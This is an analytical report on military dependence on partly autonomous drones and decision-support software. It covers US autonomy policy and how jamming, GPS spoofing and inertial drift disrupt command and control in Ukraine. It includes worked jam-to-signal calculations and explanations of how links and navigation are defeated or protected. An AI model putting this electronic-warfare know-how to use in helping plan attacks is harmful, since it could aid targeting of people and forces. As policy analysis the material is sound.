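# Military dependence on partly autonomous systems, and how an adversary can disrupt command and control

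## What partly crewed systems are and what they depend on

A partly crewed system, which some writers call "semi-manned" or "semi-autonomous", is a military system in which people and software share control. The term covers a drone that a pilot flies by radio, a boat that steers itself while somebody watches it on a screen, and a program that proposes targets to a headquarters staff. Armed forces now rely heavily on such systems. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

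Shared control makes a system more vulnerable to disruption. If a drone's radio fails, its pilot can no longer control it, whereas a tank in the same situation still has a commander, a driver and a gunner inside. An adversary who cannot shoot the drone down may still be able to cut it off from the people, signals and computers it needs.

### Four examples

The remotely flown attack drone is the simplest case. Its pilot watches the camera feed and steers by radio. In the small first-person-view type, the pilot usually wears video goggles and the drone carries the explosive into the target. Although nobody is aboard, CSIS counts three to six people behind one such hit. They include a pilot for each drone, someone who monitors the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

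Software handles more of the control when uncrewed boats operate in a supervised group. Each boat holds its own course, keeps clear of the others and reports back. One operator watches the group on a map, assigns search areas and takes direct control of a single boat when something looks wrong. Nobody can follow a dozen video feeds at once, so the operator mostly sees what the software selects.

An uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter takes short instructions from the fighter's pilot, such as to scout ahead or carry extra missiles, and software does the flying. The pilot is close by, which shortens the radio link, but also has to fly the fighter and may be under fire. Armed forces call this and similar pairings "manned-unmanned teaming." The acting US Army secretary, Adam Telle, wants this and other capabilities in service faster, by fiscal year 2028, according to National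 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Decision-support software turns large amounts of data into assessments or recommendations for a commander. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. The nearest American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. CSIS regards it as a tool for intelligence and targeting that cannot direct thousands of drones in real time.

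### Command and control, and the kill chain

All four examples are part of command and control (C2), which is the people, procedures and networks that commanders use to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. C2 is much older than computers and once included runners carrying written orders.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps for attacking a target. US officers commonly divide it into six: find, fix (establish the location), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage (strike), and assess the result. Each step depends on the one before, so an accurate missile is of little use against a launcher whose reported position is an hour old.

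### Who decides to strike

People can share control of a kill chain with machines in three ways. A person may approve each engagement. A person may supervise a machine that acts by itself and stop it if necessary. Or a person may set the task beforehand, for instance by specifying an area, a time window and a type of target, and take no further part. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal and policy analysis from July 2026, matches the popular "loop" phrases to the Pentagon's own classes, though only roughly.

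| What the person does | Popular phrase | Nearest Pentagon class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each engagement | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Remotely flown attack drone |
| Supervises and can intervene | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles unless an operator stops it |
| Sets the task beforehand | Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters |

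The Pentagon classifies a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous by who selects its targets, not by whether it flies itself. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target. Picking a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, also qualifies, but picking a general class, such as every tank of a given model, does not.

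A system's row in the table depends on its orders as well as its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can run a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If those orders changed, the same drone would move down a row.

Some cases do not fit a single row of the table. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then chose the object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Outlook India also cautions that terms such as "human in the loop" are not agreed legal categories.

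US planning points towards the systems in the lower rows of the table. In targeting guidance from April 2026, military planners envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the guidance concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

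### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest revision. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. News coverage up to early December reports no new text, so the January 2023 version is the one to use, though a replacement may have attracted little notice.

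That wording does not require a person to approve every strike. Designers must build the weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use, but "appropriate" has no formal definition. Just Security describes the vagueness as deliberate, citing American diplomats' 2016 argument that the right level varies with the setting.

The more concrete duties concern engineering and testing:

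- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures.
- The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to read the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the countermeasures they expect from an enemy can trigger a new review.

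Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets such as incoming missiles, and so are systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The text defines failure to include degraded communications, jamming, false signals, decoys, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain, so a designer should have planned for a lost link. But it measures success in minimising failure chiefly by unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. A drone that loses its link and drops into an empty field has caused no unintended engagement, but the commander has still lost the strike.

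The other issue is scope. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so headquarters software can influence which targets a force attacks without falling under these rules. CSIS wants the Pentagon to redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security prefers to keep the current structure and clarify where AI planning tools belong. The CSIS proposal is better where software picks targets and assigns weapons, because one such program can affect every weapon it directs. Its definition would still miss programs that only make recommendations, though staff can come to rely on those almost as much.

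*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which questioned officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how often projects follow Pentagon policy, and some were at an early stage. Senator Mark Kelly has sought a firmer rule than a directive by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

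### One strike and its six dependencies

Take a composite case. A reconnaissance drone finds a howitzer behind a line of trees, and an attack drone destroys it.

The strike begins with a sensor, in this case the reconnaissance drone's camera. Fog, smoke, a camouflage net or a decoy can defeat it without any electronic attack. To convert the howitzer's place in the camera's image into map coordinates, the drone needs to know its own position, which it usually gets from navigation satellites. An error in that position carries over into the target's coordinates.

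The picture and the coordinates then travel over a link, first by radio to a ground station and then through a wider network to the headquarters. There a model, software trained on many earlier images, marks the object as a probable howitzer. The model needs computing, which means processors, storage and electricity. These can be in a vehicle, in a distant data centre or on the drone itself. The last dependency is the operator, which here means everyone whose judgement the strike requires. An analyst checks the label, a commander approves the attack and a pilot flies the second drone.

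The order then travels back across the network. The attack drone may need its own position fix to reach the area, and its pilot needs live video to hit the howitzer. Afterwards someone has to check through a camera whether the howitzer is still there. A six-item list therefore understates the exposure, because the strike uses the link at least three times and the sensor at least twice. An adversary who breaks the link interrupts finding, striking and assessing at once. CSIS calls this link the shared critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which fall or drift off course without it.

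### Measuring dependence

Dependence on a component has two parts, the performance a force loses without it and the time the force needs to replace it. A partial loss that lasts for days may do more damage than a complete loss that lasts for hours. Suppose a unit strikes ten targets a day, spread evenly around the clock. If jamming (radio noise that drowns out a wanted signal) stops it completely for two hours, it loses less than one strike. If it loses its targeting software instead, and the staff can still manage seven strikes a day with paper maps and voice radio, it loses thirty strikes over the ten days it takes to replace the software.

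Engineers describe the combined effect of many components through availability, the share of the time that a component works when somebody needs it. If a strike needs every component, and the components fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of the separate values:

A = A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ × A₅ × A₆

With all six components at 0.95, A is 0.95⁶, or about 0.735, so the chain fails more than one time in four even though each component looks dependable.

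A backup helps even when it is clearly worse than the original. If one component has an independent backup with an availability of 0.80, the pair fails only when both parts are down. That happens 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 of the time, giving the pair an availability of 0.99. The chain's availability rises to 0.95⁵ × 0.99, or about 0.766.

That result holds only if the main component and its backup fail independently. One jammer can block two satellite navigation receivers from different makers if they use neighbouring frequencies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. If every outage of the main component also takes out the backup, the pair is down 5 percent of the time, as if there were no backup, and the chain's probability of working falls back to 0.735. If half of the outages are shared, the pair is down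 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.03 of the time. The chain's probability of working is then about 0.751, which is half the gain that an independent backup would provide.

These numbers are illustrative and come from no real force. They also make the defender's position look better than it is, because an average treats outages as random, whereas an adversary chooses when to attack. A link can work for 95 percent of the year and still fail during the one hour of an enemy assault. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which means performing without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. A figure such as 0.95 from peacetime service is evidence only of reliability.

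### Why forces accept the dependence

Commanders accept these weaknesses because the alternatives have drawbacks too. Uncrewed systems extend reach. In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopters to hit airfields deep inside Russia. Uncrewed systems can also be used in larger numbers than crewed forces or expensive missiles. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities, by CSIS's count, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. Low cost is part of the American plan too. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027, and the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

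The software's main attraction is speed. The planners behind the April 2026 targeting guidance expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. Using machines also puts fewer people at risk, and an uncrewed aircraft that is lost has no crew to rescue. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the search for its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

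## How jamming and false navigation signals cut machines off

The strike on the howitzer depended on radio at almost every stage. The attack drone alone needs three signals, and its pilot loses a different capability when each one fails.

The pilot's commands go up to the drone as stick movements and a few switch settings, which fit into several thousand bits a second. If the commands stop arriving, the pilot can still watch the drone but cannot steer it. The drone then follows its lost-link behaviour, the response its makers programmed for when contact ends, such as hovering, landing or flying home.

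The video a drone sends to its pilot needs hundreds of times more capacity than the control signals the pilot sends back. If the video fails, the drone still responds to the controls, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. High above open ground, a few seconds without video may do no harm, but losing it just before impact usually causes the drone to miss.

Drones only receive satellite navigation signals, and a pilot with a clear picture can often fly without them. In *Eyewitness to war*, an account of a Ukrainian drone workshop that his team visited in January 2026, Schwennesen reports that short-range first-person-view drones often carry no satellite receiver. Losing satellite navigation affects larger drones more, because they may drift off a programmed route or attach the wrong coordinates to a target, and they cannot reliably fly home. A jammer that blocks both commands and satellite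 navigation therefore removes the control link and its fallback together, which is a common-cause failure.

### The jam-to-signal ratio

Whether jamming works depends on how strong the noise is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. Engineers call this the jam-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space, with nothing in the way, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so for the command link:

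J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

The powers include antenna gain, the factor by which an antenna concentrates energy in one direction. Both distances are measured to the drone, which carries the receiver.

Suppose an operator transmits 1 watt from 5 km away from a drone and a jammer transmits 10 watts from 2 km away. The ratio of the jamming signal to the operator's signal at the drone is 10 × (5/2)² = 62.5, or about 18 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The jammer's higher power accounts for 10 dB and its shorter distance for the other 8. If the drone flies on until the jammer is 1 km away, the ratio more than quadruples, because the drone is closer to the jammer and farther from the operator. Drones are therefore most exposed near a defended target, where the pilot most needs control.

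Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, even a small jammer can be effective close to its target. *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, found roughly one major Russian electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, and at least one anti-drone set with each line infantry platoon. Russia has since put jammers on some of its Shahed attack drones to protect them from Ukrainian interceptor drones, as Ukraine's first deputy defence minister confirmed in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026). If an interceptor's pilot transmits 1 watt from 10 km away, the signal from a 0.1-watt jammer 100 metres from the interceptor would arrive 1,000 times (30 dB) stronger than the pilot's. An American analyst considered the actual results mixed so far.

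The formula leaves out terrain. A hill can shield a drone from a jammer, and a drone that dives behind trees can lose its pilot's signal even with no jammer nearby. The formula also assumes all the jammer's power falls inside the receiver's channel, and much of radio design is meant to prevent that.

### What radio designers can change

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels many times a second. A jammer that cannot predict the jumps must spread its power across all the channels or block only some of them. Losing a few commands to partial blocking hardly matters, because the radio repeats them constantly.

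A spread-spectrum transmitter combines each bit with a fast code that spreads it across a wide band. A receiver with the same code can recombine the signal, while the jammer's energy stays spread out. This strengthens the signal relative to the jamming by a factor of roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. Commands sent at 10,000 bits a second and spread over 10 megahertz gain a factor of about 1,000, or 30 dB.

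A directional antenna concentrates the power of the operator's signal on the drone, and a relay shortens the distance the signal has to travel. The table shows the effect of each change separately in the worked case.

| Change | Effective J/S | In decibels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 18 | |
| Hopping over 100 channels, with the jammer covering all of them | 0.625 | −2 | Uses channels that friendly radios may need; both ends must stay in step |
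| Spread spectrum with a gain of 1,000 | 0.0625 | −12 | Needs a wide band for a small amount of data |
| Operator antenna with a gain of 10 | 6.25 | 8 | Somebody or something must keep it pointed at the drone |
| 1-watt relay, 1 km from the drone | 2.5 | 4 | Another vehicle to fly, power and protect, and some added delay |

These factors affect how far a drone can fly before it loses its link. For example, a drone might fly straight from its operator towards a jammer 7 km away, with a receiver that needs a signal ten times stronger than the interference. An ordinary link would fail about 640 metres from the operator. The spread-spectrum link would last until the drone was about 1.7 km from the jammer, roughly three-quarters of the way there.

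None of these advantages is permanent. In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Patt (2024) said a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before its users had to reprogram or replace it. In the same month, Defense One (2024) published a figure of about three weeks, so neither number deserves much weight. Patt also testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50 percent "efficiency" with their drones, while units that waited for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20 percent. He did not define efficiency, and units with programmers may well be better in other ways.

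### Why the picture often fails before the controls

Schwennesen's team found that Ukrainian control links had become very resistant to jamming. The radios are adapted civilian hobby equipment with automatic channel switching, several receivers and live warnings of interference. Their frequency-hopping pattern is predictable enough that an adversary could in theory imitate it, but Russian units appeared much better at broadband noise than at systematic deception. Video remained the weak point, and one engineer said the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than take over the drone.

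Spreading gives video little protection from jamming because video fills so much of its channel. Ten million bits a second in a 10-megahertz band gain almost nothing, compared with a factor of 1,000 for commands. Video does have the better geometry. Its receiver is on the ground beside the pilot, so the distances that matter are from the pilot to the jammer and from the pilot to the drone. In the worked case, with the jammer 7 km away and a 1-watt video transmitter on the drone 5 km away, the ratio of jamming to signal is 10 × (5/7)² = 5.1, or 7 dB, compared with 18 dB for commands. A directional antenna on the ground helps less when the jammer is behind the drone, because the antenna then points at both.

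Ukrainian units have moved video to unusual frequencies and added repeaters. Digital video is harder to jam, but it costs more and takes longer to reach the pilot. Schwennesen contrasts delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 100 km/h a drone covers about 2.2 metres in the extra 80 milliseconds, which is enough to miss an open hatch.

Reports differ on how far drones have switched from analogue to digital links. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a progressive move to digital links with frequency hopping. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that first-person-view drones usually do better with analogue video, and Schwennesen also found analogue dominant at the front. Most likely, digital is spreading fastest on longer missions, where a slight delay matters less.

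Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency can also watch a drone's analogue video, and one of Molloy's interviewees described using this to work out where one was heading. Defenders who jam the video lose that source of warning.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

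### Why satellite navigation is easy to jam

A drone's operator can strengthen the control signal by moving closer or using more power, but a navigation satellite is about 20,000 km away, and its signal is extremely weak on arrival. A GPS satellite sends roughly 500 watts towards Earth, counting antenna gain. If a 1-watt jammer is 10 km from the receiver, its signal arrives (1/500) × (20,000/10)² = 8,000 times as strong as the satellite's, a difference of 39 dB. GPS receivers need spread spectrum to find so faint a signal at all, but even with it, jamming that strong can overwhelm many ordinary receivers.

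One defence is an antenna with several elements, which can adjust its reception to pick up very little from the jammer's direction. Schwennesen notes that such antennas are expensive and need a lot of processing. They can also cancel only a limited number of jammers. An antenna with four elements can normally cancel three in different directions, so a fourth may get through.

Ukrainian engineers also use radio beacons on the ground, whose signals are much stronger than those from satellites because the beacons are much closer. But beyond 10 km, these networks are typically accurate only to tens of metres. Schwennesen also lists correction data from base stations, which can make a satellite fix accurate to centimetres but cannot provide a fix when the receiver has lost the satellites. The engineers combine several imperfect methods, which helps as long as no single jammer can defeat them all.

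### How spoofing differs

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. In spoofing, an adversary sends imitation satellite signals with false timing. If the receiver accepts them, it calculates a false position that looks normal.

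Jamming is usually easy to detect because the receiver loses its fix, and the drone can then switch to another navigation method. A spoofed receiver still reports a good fix, so the drone may follow a false course and its operator may trust the coordinates it sends back. Spoofing is harder than jamming, though, because a well-designed receiver will reject false signals that do not agree with one another and with the drone's recent movement. Receivers can also check the direction of the signals, since real satellites are spread across the sky while a single spoofer transmits from one place. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but jammers can still drown them out with noise.

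### Why inertial sensors only buy time

An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal, so jamming cannot disrupt it. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, its gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds up the changes to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. Small sensor errors also add up, so the estimate becomes less accurate over time.

Without correction, a constant accelerometer bias *b* causes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. A bias of 0.001 g (a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared) causes an error of about 2 metres after 20 seconds, 18 metres after 60 seconds and 1.8 km after 10 minutes, so ten times as long produces a hundred times the error. A system that misjudges which way is down by only 0.06 degrees mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration, which has about the same effect as that bias.

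Jamming does more harm the longer it lasts. A weapon that loses satellite navigation for its last 20 seconds may still land close enough, but a drone on a long flight needs a better source of position. More expensive inertial sensors drift more slowly, and cameras that compare the ground with stored images can correct the drift completely when the ground is visible.

### What happened to guided weapons in Ukraine

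The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell. The gun crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell then steers by inertial sensors with GPS corrections, according to the Kyiv Post.

A May 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished in the Sun Journal, drew on confidential Ukrainian assessments written between autumn 2023 and April 2024. More than 50 percent of observed shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did after several months of Russian jamming. The final rate is uncertain, according to the assessment, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and many went unobserved.

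Patt described a steeper fall to Congress, from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks, and credited the figure to RUSI's Jack Watling. In Defense One he gave the same percentages but said the decline took "a matter of a few months", which fits the Ukrainian assessment better. The accounts differ on the speed and the starting point, but all describe a collapse. A separate *New York Times* report in The Japan Times (2024) also described two confidential Ukrainian studies in which guided projectiles worked well at first and then lost effectiveness. Two artillery commanders told the newspaper that Ukraine had stopped using the weapons.

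Jamming may not explain the whole fall in Excalibur's effectiveness. The Sun Journal's report says that guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody had established why. Crews disliked Excalibur partly because it needed slow calculations and programming before each shot.

Ukraine first used JDAM guided bombs in February 2023, and within weeks they were missing their targets by 20 metres to 1.2 km. The United States supplied a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, but it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports similar concerns in leaked American documents.

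Drift alone is unlikely to explain the largest misses. With a bias of 0.001 g, an error of 1.2 km would take about eight minutes to build up, and a glide bomb is in the air for a few minutes at most. The bombs that missed by this much probably had much worse sensors, a wrong starting position or false satellite data. A wrong starting position is plausible because, according to the Ukrainian documents, some Russian jammers also disrupted the aircraft's navigation.

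Nearly 90 percent of air-dropped GBU-39 small-diameter bombs hit their targets, according to the same documents. A version that Ukraine launched from the ground was ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief blamed jamming and tactical and logistical problems for the failure of a weapon he did not name, which outside experts took to be the ground-launched version. British Storm Shadow missiles withstood jamming better because they have two navigation methods besides GPS.

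### How many drones jamming stops

The best-known estimate of Ukrainian drone losses, about 10,000 a month, comes from RUSI's May 2023 report, which attributes it to three interviews. The report describes navigational interference only as "contributing to" the total, so the figure also includes drones that Russia shot down or that failed for other reasons. People often quote it as the number lost to Russian jamming alone.

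It is even less informative about the present. Molloy puts Ukraine's monthly use of drones at roughly 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with losses of 10,000 a month a year earlier, which suggests that the two counts cover different kinds of drone. Most first-person-view drones are also one-way weapons that their pilots expect to lose. The share of missions that fail because of jamming would be a useful measure, but no published count in Ukraine gives it for the whole front.

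Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports that share for a two-month period, citing the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. "Lost" generally means that a drone disappeared without a recorded shoot-down, so the 45% may include decoys and mechanical failures as well as drones that jamming sent off course.

### Jamming in 2025 and 2026

Watling wrote in October 2025 that electronic warfare can effectively deny part of the battlefield to radio-controlled first-person-view drones. Schwennesen concluded a few months later that interference with control links had not broken Ukraine's small-drone force. Both can be right, since a jammer may keep drones off a stretch of road for an afternoon while thousands get through elsewhere. Watling's evidence is broader, drawing on several brigades and regiments and on Ukrainian strike statistics.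 Schwennesen relied heavily on engineers who build the control radios and have an incentive to rate them highly.

Molloy's interviews help explain how so many drones get through. In 2023 most first-person-view drones used two main frequency bands. By 2025 they had spread across a range from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover all of it along the whole front. Some drones now carry SIM cards so that operators can control them over commercial mobile networks. The Institute for the Study of War reports that since late 2025 Russian forces have also extended long-range drone links with mesh networks, in which each radio passes on the others' signals.

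Jamming has disrupted navigation more than control. Schwennesen writes that forces near the front assume satellite navigation will be unavailable, and Watling calls navigation jamming a crucial means of degrading precision strikes. Ukrainian units have responded partly by keeping weapons that do not need satellites. Laser-guided artillery shells, which follow a spot of laser light on the target, are immune to radio jamming, and Ukrainian forces value them against well-protected targets.

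Heavy jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. The Ukrainian units that Watling studied jam aggressively before and during an assault to keep enemy drones away from their troops. This also disrupts the control frequencies of their own drones, so they rely more on unguided artillery until the jamming stops. Jammers on a platoon's vehicles can interfere with the platoon's own radios. Units therefore have to coordinate frequencies and timing down to the platoon level. Watling found that when they do not, they disrupt their own side and can make the operation fail.

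## What onboard autonomy restores when the link is lost

Onboard autonomy is software on a vehicle that lets it navigate, track targets or attack without a live link to an operator. Its most common use in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which takes over for the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming is usually strongest.

### A guided attack, step by step

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study drawing on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes a drone module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and searches the video for a target. In a demonstration, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. From then on, one algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame,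 another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

If the link fails after lock-on, the tracker keeps steering the drone because it needs only the camera, a small processor and the motors. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 500 metres flies by itself for 18 seconds. In some systems, the pilot can still adjust the aim if the link survives, for instance towards thinner armour.

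Video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the sequence in combat. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone loses its signal several times early in the recording. After 56 seconds, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the locked point without further commands.

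The pilot has to order the lock before the link fails for good. CSIS puts the radius of portable Russian jammers around valuable equipment at roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone locking on from 500 metres is still outside it. In the earlier worked case, stronger jamming broke even the spread-spectrum control link 1.7 km from the jammer. If that jammer stood beside the target, the pilot would lose the link before the drone was close enough for a 500-metre lock. A longer lock range helps, and in July the drone news site DroneXL (2026) described a Ukrainian model that can lock on from up to 1 km.

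Another partial remedy is a "cruise control" mode on VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. A pilot who sees interference building up can lock the drone's height, speed and direction, so that it flies straight through the jammed zone and may regain its link on the far side.

### Navigating by camera

Terminal guidance works only when the target is in view. To get within view of it without satellites or a pilot, a drone can compare its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The software first uses inertial sensors to estimate the drone's position. It then scales and rotates the camera image to look like an overhead map, compares it with stored pictures of many places near the estimate, and takes the best match as the drone's position. This removes the drift that has built up in the inertial estimate since the last match.

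Matching is much easier when it is done often. With the inertial sensors from the earlier example, the position error is about 18 metres after a minute. If the software tests one possible position per metre in each direction, it has to search a square of 36 by 36, or about 1,300 positions. After ten minutes the error is 1.8 km and the square holds about 13 million positions, many of which may look alike. Cloud, darkness, fresh snow and open water can prevent a match, and shelling can make the stored picture out of date.

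Some drones use a camera only to track how the ground moves beneath them, a method called visual odometry. It needs no map, but its errors add up, as they do in inertial navigation. The American manufacturer Skydio first limited its version to heights below 30 metres, because too few distinct ground features are visible from higher up, and later raised the limit to 300 metres.

Ukraine's long-range attack drones use stored terrain data to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border, according to CSIS. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Russia appears to be adopting the same method for the Geran, its version of the Shahed. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning to that effect from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser. A monitoring channel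 has made a similar claim about the faster Geran-5, but Ukrainian officials had not confirmed it when Zoria (2026) reported it in September in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine that satellite jamming may*.

### What a cable does better, and worse

A fibre-optic cable protects the link between pilot and drone instead of replacing it with onboard autonomy. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, and can abandon the attack at any point. Jajcay (2025) points out in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that because the drone has no radio transmitter to power, it can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

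Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team, did not fly cable-controlled drones, but several operators told him they resisted using them. The cable can snag on an obstacle, and a pilot who circles a target or doubles back may tangle it. He said a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Science at Risk's *The FPV war* puts the weight of a cable spool at 2 to 3 kg. A drone with ten-inch propellers can carry only about 2 kg in total, so the spool needs a larger drone.

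Terminal guidance is lighter and much cheaper than cable. CSIS reports that The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, whereas a 50 km spool of cable has recently cost about $2,500. Cable is still better when the pilot has to inspect a target closely or enter a building. Terminal guidance suits attacks on visible vehicles in fairly open ground, where it will probably hit a tank but not at a chosen weak point.

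### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best-known figures come from the same CSIS study, in which autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from about 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but CSIS did not measure them. The study also gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50 percent without guidance. The rate with autonomous navigation is about 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs, so much of the benefit may lie in making average pilots more effective. Training on the autonomous functions takes a day or less.

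Jajcay kept his own statistics for a team without terminal guidance. Its drones hit the intended target and exploded on 43 percent of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. If guidance had saved every drone lost to jamming, and those drones had then done as well as the rest, the success rate would have risen to 62 percent (43/69). To reach 80 percent, guidance would also have had to prevent many of the other failures, such as pilots hitting trees or losing the signal near the ground. It could not have helped on the roughly 10 percent of sorties in which the drone hit but the warhead failed to explode.

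There are few combat results for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits in ten trial launches, but a success rate of about 50 percent in the first 20 combat uses by one brigade. With so few launches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

A separate claim, that the TFL-1 module raised hit rates from 20 to 80 percent, rests on preliminary brigade-level data, according to an April article by DroneXL (2026). The article repeats a *New York Times* figure that jamming makes roughly 90 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones crash before reaching their targets. If jamming stops 90 percent, no more than 10 percent can hit, so the 90 percent loss rate and the 20 percent hit rate cannot describe the same drones. Defence Matters notes that the main TFL-1 figures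 lack outside verification and that nobody has published how often the module locks on to the wrong object.

The closest thing to an independent test is a 2026 trial by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed.

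That standard is low for judging any single product, because a module with a true hit rate of 50 percent would pass half the time. The combined result is stronger evidence, because if all seven modules had that hit rate, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6 percent. However, the rules contain no mention of jamming, and soldiers in combat also face camouflage and smoke.

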